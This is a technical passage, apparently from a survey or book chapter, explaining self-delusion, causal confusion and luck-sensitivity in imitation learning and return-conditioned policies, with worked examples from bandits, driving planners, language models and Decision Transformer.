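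The extra factor changes little when the user's messages make the facts clear, but it can change a lot when the messages are ambiguous. If the model's output also ends up in its later training data, that training reinforces its delusions.

### Counterfactual teaching

Leaving out a factor is easy when the hidden variable is written into the model, as in the bandit, but a neural network trained to predict text has no such factor to delete. Ortega and colleagues instead change what the network trains on, using a scheme they call counterfactual teaching, which requires an expert to be present during training.

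1. The trainer draws a task at random (for example, which arm is best) and reveals it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. The agent looks at the history so far and gives a probability for each action that the expert might take.
3. The agent samples an action from those probabilities. This action enters the history.
4. The expert reveals what it would have done at this point. The agent's loss is −log of the probability that it gave to the expert's action, which the trainer then discards.
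5. The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its own action, observes the response, and incurs the usual loss for that prediction. The next round begins at step 2.

The teaching is counterfactual because the loss in step 4 concerns an action that nobody took. It works because every action in the history came from an agent that couldn't see the task. The agent's past actions therefore carry no information about the hidden variable, and a network that predicts well learns not to infer the variable from them. In the bandit, after the agent pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the expert names arm 3 as its next choice about 14 per cent of the time. In recordings of the expert playing alone, it chooses arm 3 again 27 per cent of the time after the same pull and result. The paper proves that an agent with the lowest possible loss predicts the expert's action given do(past actions) and the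 past observations. The trainer only has to stop the learning signal from flowing back through the sampling in step 3.

This resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. DAgger also lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in the resulting situations. But DAgger is meant for a clone whose small mistakes take it into situations the expert never got into, where the recordings give it no guidance. Getting better at predicting the expert reduces that problem but not self-delusion, because the deluded model in the bandit already predicts the expert perfectly.

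Stored recordings alone can't replace a live expert in training. Suppose a recording begins with the expert pulling arm 3, and the agent samples arm 5. The recording doesn't show what reward arm 5 would have given, or what the expert would have done next. The trainer could switch to a recording that begins with arm 5. But arm 5 is the best arm in 60 per cent of those, because the expert knew which arm was best when choosing, so the switch would restore the correlation that the method is meant to remove. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues leave the problem open, and conclude that the trainer has to add assumptions about the hidden variable.

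### Learning the hidden variable by exploring

Even if nobody can question the expert, the imitator may still be able to explore. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that they can't see. A car trained on their driving but not given the forecast might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

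Their method trains two networks. The first learns to estimate the hidden variable from what happens when the imitator acts in the environment. The imitator can't see the hidden variable, so its actions contain no clues about it, and the network must rely on how the environment responds. This network then estimates the hidden variable for each stored recording of the expert. The second network, the policy, learns to predict the expert's action from the current state and that estimate. In use, the system alternates between updating the estimate and acting as the expert would if the estimate were correct.

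Vuorio and colleagues tested this on the five-armed bandit with episodes of 100 pulls. An ordinary clone with a memory learned almost exactly the deluded policy given by the formula. It predicted the expert's recorded actions well, but pulled the best arm much less often than the expert when it chose its own actions. The new method closely matched the policy that treats its own actions as interventions. They trained each method from scratch ten times, so this is firmer evidence than the six sample runs.

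They also used three simulated control tasks. A spacecraft has to land when the controls for its left and right engines may be swapped, a cheetah has to run at a target speed, and an ant has to run to a goal. The expert knows the controls, the speed or the goal, while the imitator gets at most a noisy hint. In all three tasks, the ordinary clone did much worse than a clone that could see the hidden information. DAgger solved the problem. The new method did as well as DAgger in two tasks and nearly as well in the ant task, where the ant may set off in the wrong direction and then benefit from an expert's corrections. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which learns a reward function from the expert and then maximises it, beat the ordinary clone at landing the spacecraft but did worse in the other two tasks.

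The conditions were favourable because the expert supplied unlimited data, the hidden variable stayed the same throughout each episode, and a simulated cheetah can explore without hurting anyone. Exploring for black ice in a real car could injure people.

Vuorio and colleagues also varied the bandit's probabilities and found when self-delusion is severe. The clone matched the expert only if the expert's choices were noisier than the environment. If the expert is nearly always right and the rewards are mostly luck, the expert's actions are the best clue in the recordings, so the clone learns to rely on actions, which are worthless as a clue once the clone chooses them itself.

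They also prove that recordings alone can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden variable must stay fixed during each recording, and each recording must be infinitely long and include every action in every state infinitely often. A single recording then shows both how the environment behaves and what the expert does there. In the bandit, the careless expert occasionally pulls each arm, so a long recording reveals which one pays best. This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, who claim only that recordings are not enough in general. Recordings are not enough in the prize-or-frog problem, for example, because the expert opens one box and never finds a frog.

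### Is self-delusion evidential decision-making?

A self-deluded model conditions on its own action when it should treat it as an intervention. EDT and CDT also differ over whether to condition or intervene, but only in how they choose an act, and they agree about what to believe once it is done. Self-delusion therefore does not by itself make a model an evidential decision theorist.

Suppose the lesion can influence Susan's decision, and she follows CDT and smokes. She now knows that she smoked, which is evidence that she has the lesion, so she should think cancer more likely than she did before. This is consistent with CDT. She ignored such evidence while comparing her options because smoking wouldn't give her the lesion. Once she has smoked, a causal decision theorist conditions on that fact just as an evidential one does.

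In the prize-or-frog problem, then, both theorists should update in the same way after opening a box and looking inside:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The inference from an action depends on whether P(a | θ) describes the expert's behaviour or the policy's own. If it describes the expert's, a causal decision theorist will be certain of the prize before looking inside, the same conclusion the sequence model reaches. If it describes the policy's own, it is 1/2 wherever the prize is, so it cancels, and an evidential decision theorist gets the right answer by ordinary conditioning, with the same result as do(a). The error is a wrong model of where the action came from, much like the offline learner's use of the wrong reference class in the smoking data.

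A policy that always treats its own actions as interventions avoids this error, but it sometimes ignores good evidence. Suppose a player can see into the boxes, opens box 1, and then, before looking at the contents, forgets what she saw. She should conclude that the prize is probably in box 1, because her earlier self knew where it was. If she treated her action as an intervention, she would still assign box 1 a probability of 1/2. A language model can be in the same position if it wrote an answer after long reasoning or with a document in view and later has only the answer. Treating actions as interventions is right in the examples of Ortega and colleagues because their policy never had access to θ.

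Self-delusion can still lead to a bad choice of the evidential kind if a policy uses the model's predictions to compare acts. Suppose the player may also decline to open a box and take +0.5 instead. The model predicts +1 for opening either box, so a policy that maximised predicted value would open one, even though the true average is 0. An evidential decision theorist who mistook the expert's record for her own would do the same. In the original problem, however, both boxes have the same conditional value, and the policy samples an action without comparing values. Its delusion is a false belief about the world, which would be just as false if the policy followed CDT.

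### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently run several experiments on language models that bear on self-delusion, though most use other names for what they found. Bandit experiments come closest to the original example. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of random pulls on ten arms, in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when its rewards had been poor. A model would behave this way if it took each pull as a sign that somebody knew the arm was good. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 per cent of the time. It mostly chose the arm with the best rewards so far, and left many arms untried. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the small model's habit comes from supervised pre-training.

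Sticking with one arm is weaker evidence of self-delusion when that arm has produced rewards. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between two arms that gave rewards equally often. They almost always tried the same arm first, and early rewards made them persist with it, while people on average split their choices evenly. A learner that favours whichever arm has produced rewards would do this without self-delusion. Training can even make models greedier. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on bandits lost less reward overall, but tended to pull the best arm either almost always or hardly ever within an episode.

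Another form of the problem appears in long, repetitive tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and replaced their earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, even though the scoring did not penalise them for starting from a wrong total. Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with histories full of mistakes. One can read this as self-delusion about the author, since in ordinary text a page of wrong sums suggests that the writer is bad at sums and will get the next one wrong too.

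The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation, or that the models may be less affected because their earlier reasoning is no longer in their context. The first explanation would fit the logic of counterfactual teaching, since reinforcement learning trains a model on histories it produced itself.

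None of this shows that it matters whether the model takes the earlier text to be its own. The best experiment on that question is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, usually with advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the advice was blank, seeing its own answer left the model about 21 percentage points too confident, although the answer gave it no new information. But when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, showing it made no significant difference.

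This is direct evidence that a language model can take its own output as evidence. It doesn't quite fit the original account, in which the model fails to distinguish its own actions from other people's. Here the model did distinguish them, but it gave more weight to its own answer, which could not have contained any information, than to another model's, which might have. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. They also found it in GPT-4o and in o1-preview, which reasons before answering, so reasoning doesn't remove every effect of this kind.

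Something similar happens in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to judge 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The judge flagged 14.3 per cent for carrying over a mistake, an assumption or a habit from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked a model to switch from one plotting method to another, and the model kept a setting from the first. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies in 96 of the flagged cases with irrelevant text of the same length, the problem went away in all of them, so length alone wasn't the cause. But irrelevant text leaves nothing to carry over, so the test can't show whether it matters that the model wrote the earlier replies itself.

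In mathematics problems that a user revealed piece by piece, deleting the model's earlier replies recovered some of the accuracy that it had lost. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) writes the general pattern as an inequality:

P(correct | user's messages, model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages)

An ideal reasoner could always ignore the replies, so it could not satisfy this inequality on average. A model that does satisfy it must be giving the replies the wrong weight.

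*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have newer versions, responded to mistakes in their own earlier turns and to mistakes from the user. Wrong answers planted in the model's earlier turns reduced accuracy by an average of 36 per cent in coding and 37 per cent in spatial reasoning. When the user suggested the wrong answer, the reductions were 45 and 39 per cent. On these tasks, the models were no more easily misled by their own supposed answers than by the user's. On controversial questions, their own supposed replies had more influence than the user's views. The models switched sides in 28 per cent of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18 per cent when it came from the user.

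Nam and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles counterfactual teaching. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on conversations with planted wrong answers, rewarding only the correct answer. When the history contained false assistant answers, these models were 43 per cent more accurate than models that had the same training without the planted errors. The benefit often didn't carry over to repeated attempts at a problem, where the earlier mistakes were the model's own. A model retrying a problem also has to solve it, and learning to disregard bad answers doesn't teach it to do that.

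## Driving policies that imitate the wrong cue

A self-deluded model draws false conclusions about something it can't see. But a cloned policy can also fail when it sees everything the expert reacted to, because it reacts to something else that was also present. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, named this problem causal confusion and illustrated it with a driving example.

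### The brake light

Two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. The images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, but the dashboard is covered in the second network's copy. Both networks learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

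A made-up example shows how easy this mistake is to learn. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 frames, in which the driver brakes for 20 pedestrians, for 50 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" then gets the driver's action wrong only at the start and end of each stop, so it makes 40 errors and is 99.6 per cent accurate. But when the network drives the car using this rule, the light is off at first, so the car never brakes for a pedestrian and the light never comes on.

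Testing the network on new recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because a human was driving in those too. In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the confounder is the previous moment. Braking a moment ago turned the light on, and the pedestrian who was there a moment ago is usually still there, so the driver is usually still braking. When the network takes over, its own actions control the light, so the correlation no longer helps. De Haan and colleagues therefore recommend learning P(action | do(state)), which is what the expert would do if someone set the state from outside. If someone had switched the light on and off while the expert drove, the expert would have ignored it.

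De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One policy also received the expert's previous action as input, either as an extra number or as a symbol in the corner of the screen. This policy either needed many more demonstrations to match the other or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions in new recordings more accurately than the other policy but scored lower when it played.

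A learner may rely on the previous action because it predicts the expert's next action well. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues found that the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the next one, while the two variables that the expert used carried 0.707 and 0.377. A learner that ranked its inputs by how well they predict would put the previous action second, even though the expert did not use it.

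They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which no misleading cue had been deliberately added. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that couldn't. But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other policy. The collision counts varied a lot, but the policy that saw the path also did worse on the other measures of driving.

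### Choosing among causal graphs

If the state has n variables, and each either influences the expert's action or doesn't, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all. For each training example, they draw a random list of n zeros and ones and blank out the variables marked zero. The network receives the list and the remaining variables, and learns to predict the expert's action from them. After training, they can set the list by hand to get a policy that relies only on the chosen variables. In the car, one list would give a policy that responds to pedestrians, and another would give a policy that responds to the light.

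Both policies fit the recordings, so choosing between them takes new information. The method can get it in two ways:

- **Expert queries.** Run a mixture of the policies, find the states where they disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. A frame with a pedestrian in view and the light off would be a good one to ask about.
- **Acting.** Let the candidate policies act, and favour the ones that earn more reward. Trying all 2ⁿ would take too long, so a linear regression estimates how much each variable helps or hurts.

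Acting identified the right variables in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it raised the score to match that of a comparable policy that had never seen the extra symbol. Expert queries also helped in MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, which asks the expert about the situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of queries to earn similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Expert queries didn't work in the Atari games, which De Haan and colleagues think is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

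The method needs the state as a list of separate variables, which a camera image doesn't provide. For the Atari games, a second network compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Deliberately mixing MountainCar's three variables together lowered the reward after expert queries from −140 to −165. Trying out candidate policies is also dangerous on real roads, because some of them ignore pedestrians.

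A standard way for software to find causes from recordings alone is to check whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, this test would have rejected every variable, because the previous state and action determine the current state. De Haan and colleagues found that even the real causes added less than 0.02 bits.

### Copying the last action

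Later work concentrated on one misleading cue, the policy's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. The previous action doesn't have to be an explicit input, because the policy can infer it from a few past images or positions. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a car that has a pedestrian in view but keeps driving as before and brakes late or not at all. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a version called the inertia problem, in which a policy given the car's speed learns that a stopped car tends to stay stopped.

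An engineer could try hiding the cue. Randomly hiding inputs during training helped in three of de Haan and colleagues' five tasks, though their own method did better overall. But other inputs often carry the same information. *Aero-VPA* (2026) trains a policy to fly a drone, and withholding the last velocity command made the policy rely on the measured velocity instead. An engineer could also give more weight in training to the moments when the expert's action changes. In the brake-light example, those are the 40 frames that the bad rule gets wrong.

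The problem hasn't gone away. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that planners can do competitively using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions, with no view of the road. One way to measure this reliance is to give a planner a false speed. Two papers did this to versions of VAD, a network that plans the next three seconds of driving from camera images, and to their own improvements on it. The errors below are average distances from where the human driver actually went:

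| Planner | True speed | Speed set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.61 m | 5.54 m |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 m | 4.08 m |
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 m | 6.94 m |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 m | 4.80 m |

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng et al., 2025) presents AdaptiveAD, which makes one plan from the scene without using the car's speed and another that uses it, then combines them. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou et al., 2026) averages over a dictionary of typical driving contexts, weighting each by how common it is overall. The same adjustment gave the causal values in the smoking example, but here it can correct only for confounders that the dictionary captures.

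Both systems make smaller errors than the planners they improve on, but setting the speed to zero still multiplies their errors by about nine, nearly as much as it does for those earlier planners. AdaptiveAD did handle an absurd speed of 100 metres per second much better than VAD, with an error of 5.06 m compared with 14.93 m. Neither test cleanly measures causal confusion, because where a car will be in three seconds depends on its speed. Even a planner that used speed correctly would do badly if its speed input were wrongly set to zero.

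*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. It tests Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. When a stationary obstacle was placed in its lane in simulation, 58.1 per cent of its planned paths hit it. The model had registered the obstacle, since a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly from the model's internal representation. But on recordings of unusual events such as roadworks, deleting the car's past motion changed how far ahead the model planned to drive about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. The written reasoning also had little effect on the plan. Turning a stopped car sideways raised the share of reasoning that called for a stop from 10 to 99 per cent, yet the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 m.

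Cercola and colleagues then added a term that pushes the path away from the obstacle as the model generates it. When the term was given the obstacle's exact position, the share of bad paths fell to 14.5 per cent without retraining. The model could therefore plan a safe stop, but usually didn't without the term. This fits the copycat account, although the study doesn't trace the behaviour to the training data.

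Reinforcement learning in simulation seems to be a more thorough fix, because a policy that copies its own last action then experiences the consequences during training. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small network in two ways on human driving logs. The cloned version scored 32 on a benchmark where other cars react to it. The reinforcement learning version, which practiced in simulation and was rewarded for staying close to the human's recorded path and speed, scored 87. Information about the car's own motion helped this version but made cloned planners worse. *CarPlanner* (2025) similarly found that hiding past motion during training helped imitation but hurt reinforcement learning.

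The benefits can come with less safe driving. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) kept the first second of recorded traffic scenes but gave the car new destinations. An imitation planner reached 31 per cent of them, and one that added reinforcement learning reached 50 per cent. But collisions rose from 16 to 22 per cent, and driving off the road rose from 9 to 27 per cent. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the imitation planner, which used the destination only to choose among paths it had already predicted.

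Some of the harm from history has causes other than copying. *MOON* (2026) studies policies that navigate by following written directions, and finds that memory makes it harder for them to recover from a wrong turn. Replacing the remembered images with copies of the current image, or with noise, left most of the harm. The replacements contain nothing about the policy's past, so copying that past can't explain the harm that remained.

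### When an imitator can see less than the expert

In the examples so far, the imitator could usually observe what the expert based its decisions on. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study cases where it can't. In their example, a drone films cars on a motorway from above. It records their positions and speeds, but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the human driver uses to decide whether to accelerate.

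The paper gives an exact test for whether an imitator can match the expert. The test uses the causal graph with the arrows that leave the action deleted. If the action and the outcome are independent in this graph given some set of variables that the imitator can use, the imitator can match the expert by copying how often the expert takes each action given those variables. If there is no such set, no method can guarantee a match from the recordings and the graph alone. The recordings don't need to include the outcome.

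In the motorway example, the tail light influences both the driver's action and how well things turn out:

acceleration ← tail light → outcome

Positions and speeds don't block this path, so the expert isn't imitable. In a toy version, the traffic and the tail light are each 0 or 1, and they match half the time whatever the traffic is. The right action is to accelerate exactly when they match. The expert sees both and always gets a reward of 1. Any policy that sees only the traffic, including the imitator's, averages 0.5.

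Now delete the arrow from the tail light to the outcome. The driver still reacts to the light, but the light no longer affects what the best action is. Writing x for the action, z for the traffic and y for the outcome, a clone that copies P(x | z) gets

P(y | do(clone)) = Σ P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z) = P(y)

where the sum runs over x and z. The clone doesn't know when the driver would have reacted to the light, but it accelerates equally often in the same traffic, and that is all that matters. Zhang and colleagues also show that cloning works when the imitator sees everything that the expert used and there are no other hidden confounders.

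Imitation can still succeed when a graph fails the test. The smoking survey fails because the lesion influences both smoking and cancer. Yet the behavioural clone earned −30.2 on average, the same as the people in the survey, because smoking adds 10 whether or not someone has the lesion. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden factor influences both action and outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through a variable that the recordings include. The expert succeeds 82 per cent of the time and a simple clone would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. But an imitator can calculate from the recorded probabilities that always taking one of the two actions would match the expert's 82 per cent.

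### Noisy measurements

The imitator often has only imprecise information about what the expert knew. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) gives the example of a driver who can feel how slippery the road is, while the recordings contain only rough signs of it, such as wheel slip. Their method, CausIL, is for cases where the sensors or the conditions may also change after training.

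Let s be the current state, such as the car's speed, and u the hidden variable. A clone that sees only s takes the action with the highest P(a | s), and CausIL takes the one with the highest P(a | do(s)):

P(a | s) = Σ P(a | s, u) × P(u | s)

P(a | do(s)) = Σ P(a | s, u) × P(u)

The two lines differ in their weights, as EDT and CDT did in the smoking example. CausIL estimates the second line without observing u, using the noisy measurement and the previous state as clues to u. It corrects for the noise by comparing how the measurement and the expert's action each vary with the previous state. This works only if both clues are informative enough. For example, if u can take five values, each clue must also take at least five.

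In simulations, the clone that saw only the state got worse when the link between the state and the hidden variable changed, and a clone that also used the measurement got worse when the measurement process changed. CausIL stayed about as accurate in both cases. Bo and Ghassami also used real intensive-care records, with a blood test as the hidden variable, and CausIL again had lower errors when conditions changed. But the records didn't include any treatments, so they had to simulate the doctors' decisions, and the result isn't yet evidence about imitating real doctors.

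CausIL's target isn't always the better one. Suppose 30 per cent of roads are icy, but 80 per cent of the slow cars in the recordings are on ice, and the expert speeds up from a low speed only on dry roads. At low speed, the clone won't speed up, but CausIL uses 30 per cent as the chance of ice and does. Speeding up is reasonable if the car was slow for a reason unrelated to ice, but dangerous if ice slowed it down. When nothing changes after training, no policy with the same inputs can match the expert more often than the clone does.

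### Is this the evidential error?

Causal confusion and the evidential choice in the smoking lesion problem arise for the same reason: the data come from someone else's actions, and a correlation that held for those actions no longer holds when the policy acts. In both cases, the policy relies on conditional probabilities when it should rely on the effects of interventions.

But EDT conditions on the act to predict how good the outcome will be, while the clone conditions on a cue to predict the act, without evaluating outcomes. The clone would keep braking in response to the light however much we changed the payoff for hitting a pedestrian, so it fails the payoff test for acting like an evidential decision theorist.

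An evidential decision theorist would probably drive better than the clone. Suppose the records included outcomes and some drivers who failed to brake. Among frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, braking would be correlated with fewer collisions, so she would brake. The evidential mistake would be to avoid braking because it is correlated with accidents, even though hazards cause both.

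More data also affects the two errors differently. In the brake-light recordings, the conditional probabilities are correct, since the driver brakes in all 20 frames where a pedestrian has just appeared and the light is still off. The network gets these frames wrong because there are so few of them, so more varied recordings would help. A larger smoking survey would only make the offline learner's misleading values more precise. Adding the urge to smoke to the survey data made the offline learner choose correctly, whereas adding the dashboard to the network's input made it drive worse.

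The motorway example looks most like the smoking lesion, because a hidden variable influences both the act and the outcome. In the toy version, though, the imitator's problem is just that it can't see the light. A causal decision theorist with the same view and a perfect model of the road would also earn 0.5. CausIL's setting is mathematically closer to EDT, since the clone uses P(u | s) where the causal target uses P(u), and no amount of data removes the difference. Even there, the clone predicts what an expert would do rather than choosing an act because of what it would indicate.

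## Policies told to achieve a high return

A policy trained to imitate a human driver copies bad driving as readily as good, because its training doesn't use outcomes. Return-conditioned policies, like the one that always smoked when asked for a return of +10, do use outcomes, but they predict the action from the return instead of estimating the return from the action.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known version, which uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It turns each recorded episode into a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go is the total reward still to come before the episode ends, which can be calculated from the recording. When the policy is running, this number is unknown, so the engineer supplies a target and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target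 is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next return-to-go is 7.

In one illustration, the policy must find the shortest path through a network of points and receives a reward of −1 for every step before it arrives. It trained only on random walks, yet it found shortest paths when given the highest possible return. On nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that deliberately keeps its Q-values low, averaged 63.9, and a policy that simply imitated the data averaged 46.4. *RvS* (2021) describes a wider family of such methods, some of which condition on reaching a goal instead of on a return.

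Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write down what such a policy learns from unlimited data:

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here R is the requested return, and P(a | s) is how often the recorded agents took action a in state s. The policy therefore starts from their habits and shifts towards actions that were often followed by a return of R.

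### The gambling problem

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong with a single choice among three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. The recorded agents chose among the three uniformly at random.

Suppose an engineer asks for a return of 1. The policy takes the first gamble with probability

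P(gamble | R = 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

and the safe action otherwise. Its average return is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because this calculation already uses the exact probabilities. The records that end in a return of 1 include the gambles that won and leave out the ones that lost, so in those records gambling looks as safe as the safe action.

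Telling a policy to achieve a higher return can lower the return it actually gets. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always earns 10 and another has a 1 per cent chance of earning 100. A policy told to achieve 100 always chooses the second action and earns 1 on average.

Paster and colleagues point out that this problem does not show up in the usual tests, such as Atari games and simulated running, because they involve little or no chance. If nothing is random, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again.

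### Goals that don't depend on luck

Paster and colleagues also prove which goals a policy trained in this way can reliably achieve, given unlimited data. A goal is reliably achievable exactly when learning that an episode went on to reach it does not change the probabilities of the environment's next response, given any history of states and actions in the records. A return of 1 fails this test, because the gamble wins half the time overall but every time among the records with that return. The goal of taking the safe action would pass.

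The first version of the proof considered only the current state. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires a policy with memory and a goal that is independent of luck given the whole history. Policies without memory still worked well in Paster and colleagues' experiments.

Their method, ESPER (short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations), replaces each episode's return with one that luck doesn't affect:

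1. A neural network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions, but penalises clusters that help a second network predict how the environment responded.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster, and every episode gets that average as its label.
3. The policy learns to predict the action from the state and the label.

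In the gambling problem, the clusters should separate the three actions, with labels of 1, −2.5 and −5. A policy told to achieve a return of 1 then always takes the safe action.

The experiments used this problem and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20 per cent chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. An agent can win by playing well or by stacking four pieces on the right and hoping. Half of the training games came from an agent that nearly always played well, and half from one that only tried the trick. The other game was a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. These are the average returns with the best choice of target, where 1 is the maximum and the standard deviations over three runs are in brackets:

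| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| CQL | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |
| ESPER | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |

The difference between Decision Transformer's gambling score and the calculated −0.17 is well within the noise. Training on all 5 million steps of the 2048 dataset, instead of 5 per cent of them, didn't improve the return-conditioned policy. There were only three runs, and the tasks were chosen to expose the flaw, but the arithmetic of the gambling problem supports the same conclusion. CQL, which estimates values, did worse than ESPER at both 2048 and Connect Four, and worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so estimating values isn't always enough in practice.

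ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and its clusters can vary from one training run to the next. Yang and colleagues add that two very different behaviors may have the same average return, in which case the policy mixes them. In their alternative, the policy conditions on a learned summary of the episode's future, and training penalizes any information about luck in that summary. A separate network then estimates the return for many possible summaries, and the policy uses the one with the highest estimate.

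### When asking for a high return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which return-conditioning comes close to the requested return:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes achieve that return.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action has a usual result, and the environment departs from it with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as in Decision Transformer.

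For a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is 0 and the engineer asks for the best return achievable from each starting state, the policy is optimal. But the guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises. With ten steps, a 1 per cent chance of a surprise at each step, and one episode in ten achieving the target, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 12 points, more than the 10 available.

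Choosing the target return more carefully doesn't always help. In another of their examples, with one probability filled in, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.01; otherwise both return 0. The recorded agents took the good action only 1 per cent of the time. Successes in the data are then split equally between the two actions, so a policy told to achieve 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. Telling it to achieve 0, the only other return in the data, gives a much lower average.

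Even without randomness, return-conditioning has trouble combining the best parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. If one recording shows how to get from A to B and another how to get from B to C, there may be no recording with a high return that starts at A. Q-learning can solve this by learning the value of being at B and then crediting actions that lead there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods like Q-learning did much better than return-conditioning on maze tasks that need stitching. Return-conditioning did well on a pen-handling task with a small set of good, though not optimal, human demonstrations.

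### Later methods

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses stitching by estimating, at each step, the highest return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, and using that as the target. This raised Decision Transformer's average score on the nine running and hopping datasets from 74.7 to 76.5, while QT, which also uses Q-values, averaged 89.8. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) makes a simpler change, giving the network only the current return-to-go because the earlier ones are unnecessary and hurt performance. Neither change accounts for luck in the recorded returns. In Yang and colleagues' example, the highest recorded return is 100, so Liu and colleagues' rule, taken literally, would still choose the long shot.

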